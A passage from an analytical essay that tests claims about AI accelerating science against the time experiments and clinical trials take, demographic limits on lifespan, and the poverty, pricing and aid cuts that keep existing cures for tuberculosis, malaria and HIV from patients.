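The formula also describes only one project. With enough laboratories, AI could run a hundred such projects at once, and the results would all arrive soon after the first seven years. Latency is the shortest time a sequence of dependent steps can take, however many sequences run in parallel. If a treatment needs three successive rounds of experiments and each takes two years, it will take at least six years, even with a thousand laboratories.

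This is why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Researchers could do enough work in parallel, but they would have only a year to run animal experiments and build new equipment, so they would have to get a great deal right the first time.

Parallel attempts also help much less if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose ten drug candidates each have a 10% chance of working. If the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one works, and with 44 candidates it rises to 99%. But suppose all the candidates rely on one theory of the disease, which has a 50% chance of being right, and each has a 20% chance of working if it is. Each candidate still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only 45% with ten candidates and 50% with a thousand. To raise it further, researchers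 need a different theory, which may mean waiting for the first results.

Millions of copies of the same AI model could easily have this problem. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026) points out that agreement among several models proves little if they share training data and weaknesses. It recommends reserving some experimental capacity for tests that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of a programme. Some evidence suggests that AI already narrows research. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that the tools help individual scientists while science as a whole concentrates on fewer topics.

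### The argument from growing research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reach a conclusion similar to Amodei's with a different argument. They think AI will more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could do the same thinking. Each year, efficiency improvements let the same hardware run about ten times as many copies of a model of given ability, and the hardware for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these could make AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades and possibly much sooner, total research effort would start to grow at close to AI's rate.

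To estimate how much growth a century in a decade requires, they use a standard model from economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. λ is set at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and β is set at 2.4, because ideas become harder to find as technology advances. To make technology advance ten times faster, *S* first has to rise about 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. To keep up that pace, *S* then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years the total increase is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620-fold.

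MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. Growth of just over 2.5-fold a year would meet it in a decade. Their conservative scenario has growth of fivefold a year, which reaches about ten million-fold in the same time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, at about tenfold a year, and calls this conservative. That is lower than MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of 25-fold, but still more than enough to meet the requirement.

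The weak point is therefore the allowance for everything that isn't thinking. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version of the model in which extra researchers run out of work they can do in parallel. Ten million times as many researchers then make technology advance about 13 times faster. This is still more than the tenfold speedup they need, but they concede that the case is no longer clear, especially once they add back the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

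Their conclusion is also about average progress across technologies. They write that a century of progress could happen even if medicine made none, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced enough. They expect slower gains in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. Someone could therefore accept their argument and still doubt that AI will end most disease by 2050.

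### When thinking and experiments are poor substitutes

Kording and Marinescu, one an AI expert and the other an economist, offer a way to state the disagreement as a number. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which includes everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector. They are mainly interested in wages, but the same equation can describe a laboratory. It is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

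Y = (a × P^r + (1 − a) × I^r)^(1/r)

*Y* is output, *P* is physical work, *I* is intelligence and *a* is the weight on physical work. The exponent *r* describes how well physical work and intelligence can replace each other. They are perfect substitutes if *r* is 1, and poor substitutes if it is below zero. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*).

With equal weights and an exponent of −1, the equation becomes Y = 2/(1/P + 1/I). Suppose physical work (*P*) and intelligence (*I*) both start at 1, so that output is 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Output can never go above 2 unless physical work also increases. Doubling physical work would raise that limit to 4.

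The ceiling depends heavily on the exponent, as these results with equal weights and fixed physical work show:

| Exponent r | Elasticity | Output with 10 times the intelligence | Output with 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

When MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical work, they give thinking a weight of 0.7 and everything physical a weight of 0.3, and they use an exponent of zero, which rules out a ceiling on total research effort. With the same weights but an exponent of −1, total research effort could rise at most 3.3-fold, far below 620-fold, unless laboratories expanded too.

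Kording and Marinescu assume an exponent below zero, borrowing the value other economists estimated for labour and machinery in manufacturing. They also point out that cheap computers brought only moderate economic growth, and that as the number of researchers has grown, each has contributed less. This evidence suggests diminishing returns, but it comes from people and older machines, neither of which could redesign an experiment in the way Amodei expects AI to. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI and laboratory work. It probably differs between fields and is probably higher over twenty years than over two, because people have time to build new equipment and develop new methods.

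The production function leaves out latency, the time each experiment takes. Researchers can buy ten times as many mice, but the mice won't age any faster. A forecaster needs Amdahl's law to estimate when the first result will arrive, and the production function to estimate how many results will follow.

### What has happened so far

Scientists already use AI heavily, though not yet the powerful AI that Amodei describes. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. In a 40-hour week, that would mean working about 1.2 times as fast.

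According to Gamble's interview with Codreanu, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), nearly half of those surveyed reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Kording and Marinescu's model would predict such a backlog if experiments are the limiting factor. However, the backlog may just mean that weak hypotheses have become easy to produce, in which case it does little harm. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists spent a lot of time checking AI output and were tending towards safer questions.

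Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions with its AI model. *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports the resulting estimate that today's AI could take over 27% to 52% of researchers' hours on a new project, with a median of 38%. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did that work instantly, research would go only 1.4 to 2.1 times faster, or 1.6 times at the median. The study's own economic model gives similar figures for the most favourable fields, with output about doubling in statistics and computer science.

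A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that output in those two fields could rise 15- or 16-fold if AI took over every step that isn't physical. It adds that the researchers present these figures as scenarios rather than forecasts, and that scientists hardly used AI for most physical tasks. A 16-fold gain is possible in statistics because so little of the work is physical. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

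These figures all rely on scientists' own estimates or on models, but one experiment measured social scientists' output directly. In March 2026 Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. It gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to its own agent, Claude Code. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers, according to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026).

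Six months is short for social science, where a paper can take years, so the extra projects may still produce papers. Many people in the control group also used AI, which made the two groups more alike. For analysis, 42% of those given access used it, compared with 35% of the control group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a large long-run effect. It is better evidence that extra activity early in a project takes time to become finished work, even in a field with few laboratories.

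Observed gains look much larger where a computer can do all the work, including the checking. Besides the proofs of 2026, DeBardeleben gives the example of the degree–diameter problem, the problem of finding the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a given number of steps. Researchers keep a public table of the best known answers for 126 versions of the problem. Between January and early October 2026, they recorded 192 improvements to 80 of those versions. The older records are incomplete, so nobody can say exactly how unusual this was or how much of it AI caused.

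Scientists expect more from AI than the experiment has shown so far. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, reports that 98% of the scientists it surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

### Can AI find ways round the limits?

Optimists accept that experiments are slow but say that plentiful intelligence would make each one more valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the best ones and analysing the results. AI could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and eventually run laboratories with robots. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) adds that AI can compare hypotheses with past results on a scale no person could match, which would improve the design of the next experiment.

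DeBardeleben agrees that AI will make it easier to choose and check ideas, but argues that reasoning can't replace measurements nobody has made. A simulation is trustworthy only where people have compared it with real data, so better simulations increase the demand for good measurements. Laboratories where AI chooses, runs and analyses experiments help most with standard samples and procedures, and much less with fieldwork or one-off observations.

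DeBardeleben also describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues, who let an AI system build a network of scientific concepts over up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the network further from where it had started, although the system kept finding new connections among them. We would expect this pattern if thinking without new evidence had diminishing returns, but one system isn't enough to establish that.

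Which side is closer to right probably depends on the type of research. A biologist who wants to know whether a protein binds to a drug may be able to replace most of the experiments with a good model. Someone who wants to know whether the drug is safe over ten years will mostly have to wait, unless an early sign reliably predicts the outcome. Kording and Marinescu say optimists need to show either that intelligence can already largely replace physical work or that technology will keep turning physical tasks into ones a computer can do.

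The time a project takes is better evidence of which side is right than the number of papers or hypotheses, because both sides expect AI to produce a great many of those. If AI is finding ways round the limits, the time from a new hypothesis to a confirmed result should fall in laboratory fields too, and researchers should need fewer rounds of experiments. If it isn't, biology will fall further behind mathematics and computing each year.

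Prices may give an earlier signal. If experiments are the limiting factor, wages for skilled technicians and the price of instrument time should rise while analysis gets cheaper. In medicine, forecasters can also watch whether regulators begin to accept tests on cells or simulations in place of animal studies and parts of human trials. Each replacement removes a slow step and could save far more time than faster analysis by AI.

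## Disease and lifespan

The boldest predictions about AI and human welfare concern disease. Some include dates, so a forecaster can compare them with how long drugs take to develop and with what demographers know about death rates.

### How the claim changed

In 2024 Amodei listed what biology might achieve if it made a century of progress in 5 to 10 years. His list starts with reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease and the elimination of most cancer, with deaths and new cases both perhaps falling by 95% or more. It also includes prevention and cures for genetic disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, better treatment of most other conditions, such as heart disease and diabetes, and more control over things like weight and fertility. The last item is a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years.

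Amodei's timeline starts only when powerful AI exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. If powerful AI came early, the world might achieve the whole list between 2031 and 2036, 7 to 12 years after the essay. He expected to be wrong about details. Some rare cancers might persist, and doctors might never undo the damage in people who already had Alzheimer's.

At Davos in January 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that a doubled human lifespan might be possible in 5 to 10 years (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*). In a video for potential investors that Anthropic released on November 10, 2026, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, 2026, *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer*).

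The deadline has hardly changed, since ten years from that video is late 2036. But the date is no longer explicitly tied to when powerful AI arrives, and the promised outcomes are more ambitious. The earlier promise was better treatment for heart disease and prevention of Alzheimer's, whereas now both are supposed to become relics. It is also hard to score whether a disease has become a "relic". The essay expressed the hope that today's children would one day think of disease as people now think of smallpox, scurvy and bubonic plague. Smallpox has been eradicated, but people still get scurvy and plague.

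Amodei had a financial interest in being believed. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and the company has been buying biotech start-ups and has begun its own drug discovery, according to *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것* (박, 2026). That is a reason to discount the video, but a weaker reason to discount the essay, which came out two years before the share sale. He may also have a personal motive. *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) describes him recalling a treatment that came too late for his father. He had been more guarded in August, when he wrote that most people find the statement that AI will cure cancer deceptive (박, 2026). That same month, he said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not delivered, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin,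 2026).

In the essay, Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and concludes that medicine is on course to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that pace, the rate falls by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in 100. A 95% fall takes 148 years, so even a full century of progress in a decade would not achieve it. Some of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which faster research would not repeat.

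Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and the drug design company Isomorphic Labs, has a similar deadline. *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (2026), a June interview, introduces him as believing that AI will help cure every disease within a decade. "Help cure" is a weaker claim than "cure". He was more specific in a podcast interview covered by Hvylya's *Hassabis outlines a two step strategy for AI to transform drug discovery*, where he expected a complete system for designing drugs within five to ten years and described clinical trials as the harder problem after that. If trials still take about a decade, most drugs from that system would reach patients 15 to 20 years after he spoke. Meeting his ten-year deadline would therefore require much faster trials as well as better drug design.

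### What doctors and drug developers replied

Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in ten years. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects other replies, several from people who like AI. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the goal unattainable, though he described himself as very optimistic about AI and health. He also considers himself a "superfan" of Hassabis, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*.

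Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, raised two objections in a short post. He wrote that biology is largely unmapped and that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning that randomized human trials are the step that takes longest.

One obstacle is a lack of knowledge about biology. Rich Law, another critic Marcus quotes, estimated that data exist for less than 1% of biology. Researchers still disagree about what causes Alzheimer's, for example. Amodei accepts this, but thinks better measuring tools would solve this kind of puzzle. He may be right. Still, the lack of knowledge is a better reason to doubt a ten-year deadline than to think a disease will never be curable, because researchers have to understand the disease before they can run the trials.

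Even if AI found the right drug tomorrow, trials would delay its use. Nicolas Kirchuk, who heads a cancer drug company, pointed out that a drug that enters trials now will reach patients in the 2030s. He thought it realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, as many do with HIV. Law expected AI to produce "a few better drugs slightly faster". Similarly, Pfizer's Chris Boshoff sees AI spreading gradually through drug development, according to Newsroom America.

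A third objection is that treatments may not reach the people who need them. Amodei replies that medicine has an unusually good record of getting treatments to people, since doctors generally use drugs once they exist, though he accepts that poverty could allow infectious diseases to persist in some places. The treatment of high blood pressure suggests that he is too optimistic. High blood pressure is a leading cause of heart disease, and cheap, effective pills have existed for decades. Yet WHO estimated that 1.4 billion adults had the condition in 2024 and that only a little over a fifth had it under control. Many had not been diagnosed, and others had stopped taking their pills. A better pill would help some of these people, but a cure for heart disease that depends on regular treatment would face the same problems.

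### From an idea to an approved drug

Drug developers first choose a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease. They design a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. In phase 1 trials, they look for a safe dose in a small group of people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials give the first real evidence of whether the drug works, usually in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and a regulator reviews the results.

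The table combines two standard sources. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul and colleagues, 2010) provides the figures for the work before human trials. The other figures come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), in which BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, followed nearly 10,000 drug programmes. The last column is a judgement.

| Stage | Typical time | Share that moves on | What AI can shorten |
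|---|---|---|---|
| Target, design, tests in cells and animals | 5.5 years | 35% | Most of the design; less of the animal testing |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | Planning and paperwork |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | Planning, recruitment and analysis, but not the time patients take to respond |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | The same as in phase 2 |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | Preparing and checking documents |

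The whole drug development path takes 16 years, including 10.5 after the first human trial begins. Multiplying the last four success rates gives a 7.9% chance that a drug entering trials is approved. Hassabis uses similar round numbers, ten years and 10%, in Business Chief's *Inside Google Deepmind's CEO's Plans For The Future of AI*.

If AI had cut the length of the first stage to zero on the day of Amodei's video, drugs could have entered trials that day. At the usual pace, they would win approval in the spring of 2037, after his deadline, and patients would still have to receive them. To meet the deadline, the cures would have to be in trials already or go through trials faster than usual.

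Some of that is possible. The 10.5 years include a lot of time when nobody is observing patients, such as months spent finding hospitals, recruiting volunteers and writing up results. Constantin reports that Anthropic's founders told investors the company's AI can cut the writing of trial reports "from months to minutes". AI could save a year or two across all the phases by shortening these steps, without changing how long anyone takes a drug.

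AI could save more time by preventing failures. Seven in ten drugs that enter phase 2 go no further, often because the target turns out not to matter much in people. If better biology doubled the phase 2 success rate, the overall chance of approval would double too, to nearly 16%. Researchers would need fewer attempts, though a drug that was going to succeed anyway would take just as long. A drug that fails at the end of phase 2 has been in human trials for about six years, and if its successor depends on what researchers learned from the failure, those years add to the successor's own 10.5.

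### Do better drugs need shorter trials?

The statistics support Amodei's argument that trials are slow mostly because drugs are weak. In a trial that compares two equal groups, the evidence comes from events, such as deaths or new diagnoses, and a standard formula gives the number needed:

events needed ≈ 42 / (ln *h*)²

Here *h* is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the untreated group. The 42 comes from the usual standards of a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. A trial needs about 840 events to detect a 20% cut in risk and 87 to detect a 50% cut. For a 90% cut the formula gives only eight, though it is rough for such small numbers.

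How long the trial lasts depends on how quickly those events happen. The Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech had ideal conditions for a quick result, because its main trial began in late July 2020, in the middle of a pandemic. By mid-November 170 participants had fallen ill, 162 of them on placebo and eight on the vaccine. American regulators authorised emergency use on December 11.

The trial was fast but large, enrolling more than 43,000 people because only a small share of any group would catch the disease within a few months. Governments had also promised to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and the developers overlapped phases that normally follow one another. Researchers had followed most participants for only about two months after their second dose, so nobody yet knew how long protection would last.

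As Amodei expects, a stronger drug can be tested much faster. Suppose a hypothetical Alzheimer's prevention trial has 1,000 older people in each group, and 2% of the untreated group develop dementia each year. If the drug halves the risk, there are 30 cases a year across both groups and the trial needs about three years. If the drug cuts the risk by only 20%, the same trial would need 23 years.

The brain changes that lead to dementia begin 15 to 20 years before symptoms. If a drug works only when people start it in their fifties, hardly anyone in either group of a trial will develop dementia in the first decade. Most of those who do will already have had the disease when the trial began, so the drug may appear useless even if it works well.

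Real prevention trials therefore recruit people who already have signs of the disease, but they are still slow. The A4 study gave the antibody solanezumab or a placebo to 1,169 people aged 65 to 85 who had no symptoms but had raised levels of amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's. Treatment lasted about four and a half years. Recruitment started in 2014, and nine years later, in 2023, the researchers reported that the drug had not slowed decline.

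A reliable early marker would let researchers see within months whether a drug was working. Regulators have already used amyloid this way. In January 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration gave the antibody lecanemab early approval because it cleared amyloid, and an 18-month trial with about 1,800 patients confirmed that it slowed decline by 27%. An earlier antibody, aducanumab, had won approval on the same marker in 2021, but its benefit to patients remained in dispute, and its maker discontinued it in 2024. A marker can therefore cut years from a trial, but only after other long trials have shown that changing it helps patients.

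### How drugs designed with AI have done in trials

The best-known result is for rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. AI helped choose both the target and the molecule, and the company went from starting the programme to human trials in about two and a half years, around half the usual time.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a phase 2a trial that randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were somewhat more common at the two higher daily doses than on placebo. The amount of air patients could force out of their lungs rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest single dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres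 on placebo.

That is encouraging, because patients with this disease normally get worse. But only 18 people received that dose and 17 received the placebo. The 95% confidence intervals were 11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and −116 to +76 for the placebo, which overlap. The trials that tested nintedanib, a standard treatment, included more than 1,000 patients and lasted a year. Rentosertib needs a trial of similar size and length before anyone can call it a success.

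Another drug, zasocitinib, has gone further. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that the pill, which treats the skin disease psoriasis, had met its goals in phase 3, with more than half of patients reaching clear or almost clear skin by week 16. Its designers used physics simulations together with machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. The computers helped with the chemistry, but the riskiest biological question was already settled, since regulators had approved another drug against the same protein in 2022.

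Computers can also find new uses for old drugs. In 2020 researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used AI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. American regulators authorised it for some hospital patients nine months later. This was quick because doctors already knew the drug's dose and risks. In a trial with 1,525 patients, 8% of those on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 13% on placebo. But the approach doesn't always work. The company Recursion used AI to identify another old compound, REC-994, as a possible treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Early scans looked promising, but longer follow-up did not confirm them, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

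*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted successes and failures up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, far above the usual rate. In phase 2, four out of ten succeeded. With so few drugs, the true phase 2 success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so this result is compatible with no improvement. The results from the two phases make sense if AI is already good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules but not yet much better than people at choosing what those molecules should act on.

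The first stage can still take a long time, even for Isomorphic Labs, the company with perhaps the strongest design tools. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) described it as preparing its first human trials. Sixteen months later, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion and had positive preclinical results, but Hassabis still spoke of moving its first programmes "towards clinical trials".

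### Why ending a disease adds only a few years

Even if all these drugs worked, people would not live to 150. In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that death rates rise exponentially with age after early adulthood, as Society of Actuaries' *The Potential Impact of AI on Human Longevity* (2025) explains. In rich countries the rate doubles roughly every eight years. Halving everyone's risk of death therefore gives each adult the risk of someone eight years younger, and adds about eight years to life expectancy. More generally, if medicine removes a share *c* of deaths at every age:

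years gained ≈ 8 × log₂(1 / (1 − *c*))

Cancer causes up to a quarter of deaths in rich countries, but eliminating it would add only about 3.3 years to average life expectancy. The gain is small because most of the people saved would be old and would later die of something else, such as heart disease, dementia or an infection. The quarter of people who would have died of cancer, though, would gain about 13 years each.

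Halving death rates at every age adds 8 years to life expectancy, and cutting them by 90% adds about 27. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 150 would require death rates at every age to fall to about 1/430 of their current level. No plausible list of separate cures would do that, because people would still grow frailer as each disease was cured.

Amodei calls a doubling of lifespan "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. He accepts that the means would be different this time, but that difference undermines the case for extending the trend. Generations' *The End of Aging as We Know It* points out that most of the past gain came from preventing early deaths, especially of babies and from infections. Saving a baby adds seventy or eighty years to a life, and rich countries have few such deaths left to prevent. Maximum lifespan has not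 risen as much as the average. The longest known life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

### What demographers expect

In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, Olshansky and colleagues (2024) examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. They defined radical life extension as a gain in life expectancy of three years per decade, roughly the pace in rich countries for much of the twentieth century. Gains have generally slowed since 1990. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself.

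*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) reached a similar result with a different method. It forecasts the average lifespan of people born in the same year, which differs from period life expectancy because it follows real people through the death rates of their whole lives. In 23 rich countries, average lifespan rose by 0.46 years per birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, all six of the paper's forecasting methods showed gains slowing by 37% to 52%, to roughly 0.2 to 0.3 years per birth year. None of these generations is forecast to reach an average lifespan of 100.

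More than half of the slowdown comes from death rates under the age of five, which have little further to fall. The early lives of these people are already on record, so the finding is more reliable than most long-range forecasts. It is less reliable about their old age, because all six methods extend past patterns in some way.

Demographers have repeatedly predicted limits to life expectancy that countries then exceeded, on average five years after publication. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) showed that women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest had risen by almost two and a half years per decade since 1840. That trend does not support a lifespan of 150 in the near future, because going from 85 to 150 at two and a half years per decade would take 260 years.

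The demographic evidence strongly suggests that better versions of today's medicine will not double the human lifespan. It is much weaker evidence about whether a new kind of drug could, and Olshansky and colleagues explicitly make an exception for such a drug.

### What slowing ageing would do

A treatment that slowed ageing would make death rates double less often. Suppose people take it from the age of 30, when they can expect to live about 50 more years. If death rates follow Gompertz's pattern, slowing ageing by a tenth would add about four years, more than a complete cure for cancer would. Slowing it by half would raise the average lifespan to about 114. Reaching an average of 150 would require slowing ageing to 30% of its present speed. Such a treatment would probably delay dementia, heart disease and cancer together, so many of the added years could be healthy.

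Drugs can extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, according to Amodei. People already live far longer for their size than rats do, so the same drugs may extend human life by less. The early marker of ageing that Amodei hopes for would have the same weakness as amyloid, because researchers would still need to establish that people whose marker improves live longer.

A drug that slows ageing doesn't make anyone younger, so its benefits arrive gradually and go mostly to people who start taking it early. A 70-year-old in a rich country can expect to live about 16 more years. A drug that halved the speed of ageing from that birthday on would raise this to about 21. A 30-year-old who started the same drug would gain 34 years, but almost none of them would come before the 2080s, even if the drug were available in 2036. A treatment would have to reverse ageing, rather than slow it, to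 help people who are already old much more than this or to double life expectancy within a decade or so.

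## From a working solution to its use: infectious disease, poverty and institutions

Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the 1950s. A few days of pills clear most malaria infections, and people with HIV who take their medicine can expect a nearly normal lifespan. Yet in 2025 tuberculosis killed 1.13 million people, malaria 634,000 and AIDS 570,000. The total, 2.3 million, is slightly too high because some people who had both HIV and tuberculosis are counted twice.

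In *Can AI cure cancer?*, Constantin (2026) quotes a letter in which Anthropic's founders told investors that AI could cure several groups of diseases, including "the major infectious diseases". Cures for tuberculosis and malaria already exist, and whatever keeps them from patients would probably delay new cures too.

### Why people still die of curable diseases

*WHO report* (Smith, 2026) gives figures for each step of tuberculosis care. About 10.6 million people fell ill in 2025, and health services diagnosed and reported 8.4 million of them. Treatment succeeds for about 90% of patients with ordinary tuberculosis, but only about 70% of those with strains that resist rifampicin, the most effective standard drug. About 370,000 people developed resistant tuberculosis, and 42% of that number started treatment.

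Multiplying the last two figures suggests that only 29% of people with resistant tuberculosis are successfully treated. If AI found a drug that always worked and it went to the same patients, the share would rise to 42%. Giving today's drugs to everyone who needs them would raise it to 70%. The calculation is rough because the success rate comes from people who started treatment in 2023, but better delivery would clearly help more people than a better drug.

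Cost keeps many people away from clinics. In 41 national surveys, tuberculosis cost 47% of affected households more than a fifth of their yearly income in medical bills, fares and lost wages. Poverty also makes people ill. WHO's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges* (2025) lists undernutrition among the main risk factors, along with HIV, diabetes, smoking and alcohol.

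The law is often an obstacle to treating HIV. About 9 million of the 41 million people with the virus were not on treatment in 2025, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026). Sex work is a crime in 168 countries and gay sex in 66, and people who fear arrest avoid testing and treatment. Burkina Faso and Niger added laws against gay sex in 2025.

Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV for six months at a time, shows how price and commercial interests can slow the spread of a very good product. In a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received it caught HIV. By the end of March 2026, it had reached just over 6,000 people in five African countries (Anderson, *HIV Response Faces ‘Biggest Storm’ in Its History After Funding Nosedive*, 2026). South Africa launched it in June and had started more than 55,000 people on it by 7 September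 (allAfrica, *South Africa*, 2026). In November, the first generic versions reached Zambia and Uganda (The Global Fund, *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries*, 2026). Generic manufacturers have agreed to charge about $40 a year, while the American list price is about $28,000.

Brazil took part in the trials, but the drug's maker, Gilead, has not licensed cheap copies for sale there. Gilead would lose sales in a large middle-income market if it did, and drug companies argue that such sales pay for research. Brazil is considering overriding the patent. AI could lower the cost of inventing the next drug, which would weaken the companies' argument, but they would still have an interest in charging high prices.

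The main thing malaria programmes lack is money. They had $3.55 billion in 2025, 38% of what WHO says they needed, which left them about $5.8 billion short. WHO's summary of its latest malaria report, published by allAfrica (2026), also shows that the parasite and the mosquito keep evolving, a problem that money alone won't solve. Ten African countries have confirmed or suspected partial resistance to the main treatment, 49 countries have found mosquitoes that resist at least one insecticide, and a mosquito that thrives in cities has spread to nine African countries since 2015. Researchers therefore have to keep inventing new tools just to preserve past gains, and AI could help. Still, 13 countries have eliminated malaria since 2015 with the tools already available.

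### What the aid cuts did

Rich countries made the delivery problem worse in 2025 by cutting total foreign aid by 23.3%, the largest yearly drop on record (OECD, 2026). OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) projects that health aid will fall by 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026, with cuts of 60% for malaria and 57% for tuberculosis.

Some services shrank immediately. Anderson reports that the number of people who took preventive HIV drugs at least once in the year fell by 38% across 62 countries. HIV testing fell by 22% in the worst-affected countries that the main American programme supports.

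Deaths have not yet risen in the same way. Tuberculosis deaths fell by 4% in 2025, and AIDS deaths were at their lowest in more than 30 years. Malaria deaths rose by about 6,000, or 1%, according to ABC News' *Malaria cases and deaths rose in 2025 as funding gaps persisted* (2026), but that change is too small to attribute to the cuts. *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026) reports that WHO saw no clear harm to tuberculosis services in the 2025 data. One reason is that affected countries pay for most tuberculosis care themselves. According to Smith's figures, donor money fell by 14%, to $940 million, but total funding rose by 9%, to $6.6 billion.

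This is only mildly reassuring. Untreated HIV usually takes years to kill, so most people infected because of the cuts are still alive. The cuts also damaged the systems that record deaths.

Estimates of the eventual death toll from the aid cuts vary widely. The Center for Global Development (2025), a research group in Washington, divided the money cut by the average cost per life saved, which it put at $3,457 for American health aid. Health spending in 2025 was $3.1 billion lower than in 2024, which implies about 900,000 deaths, but only about $0.8 billion lower than in 2023, which implies about 250,000. The method also assumes that officials cut the most useful programmes as deeply as the rest, and that no one else steps in. The group calls such figures "guesswork" until someone collects data on the ground.

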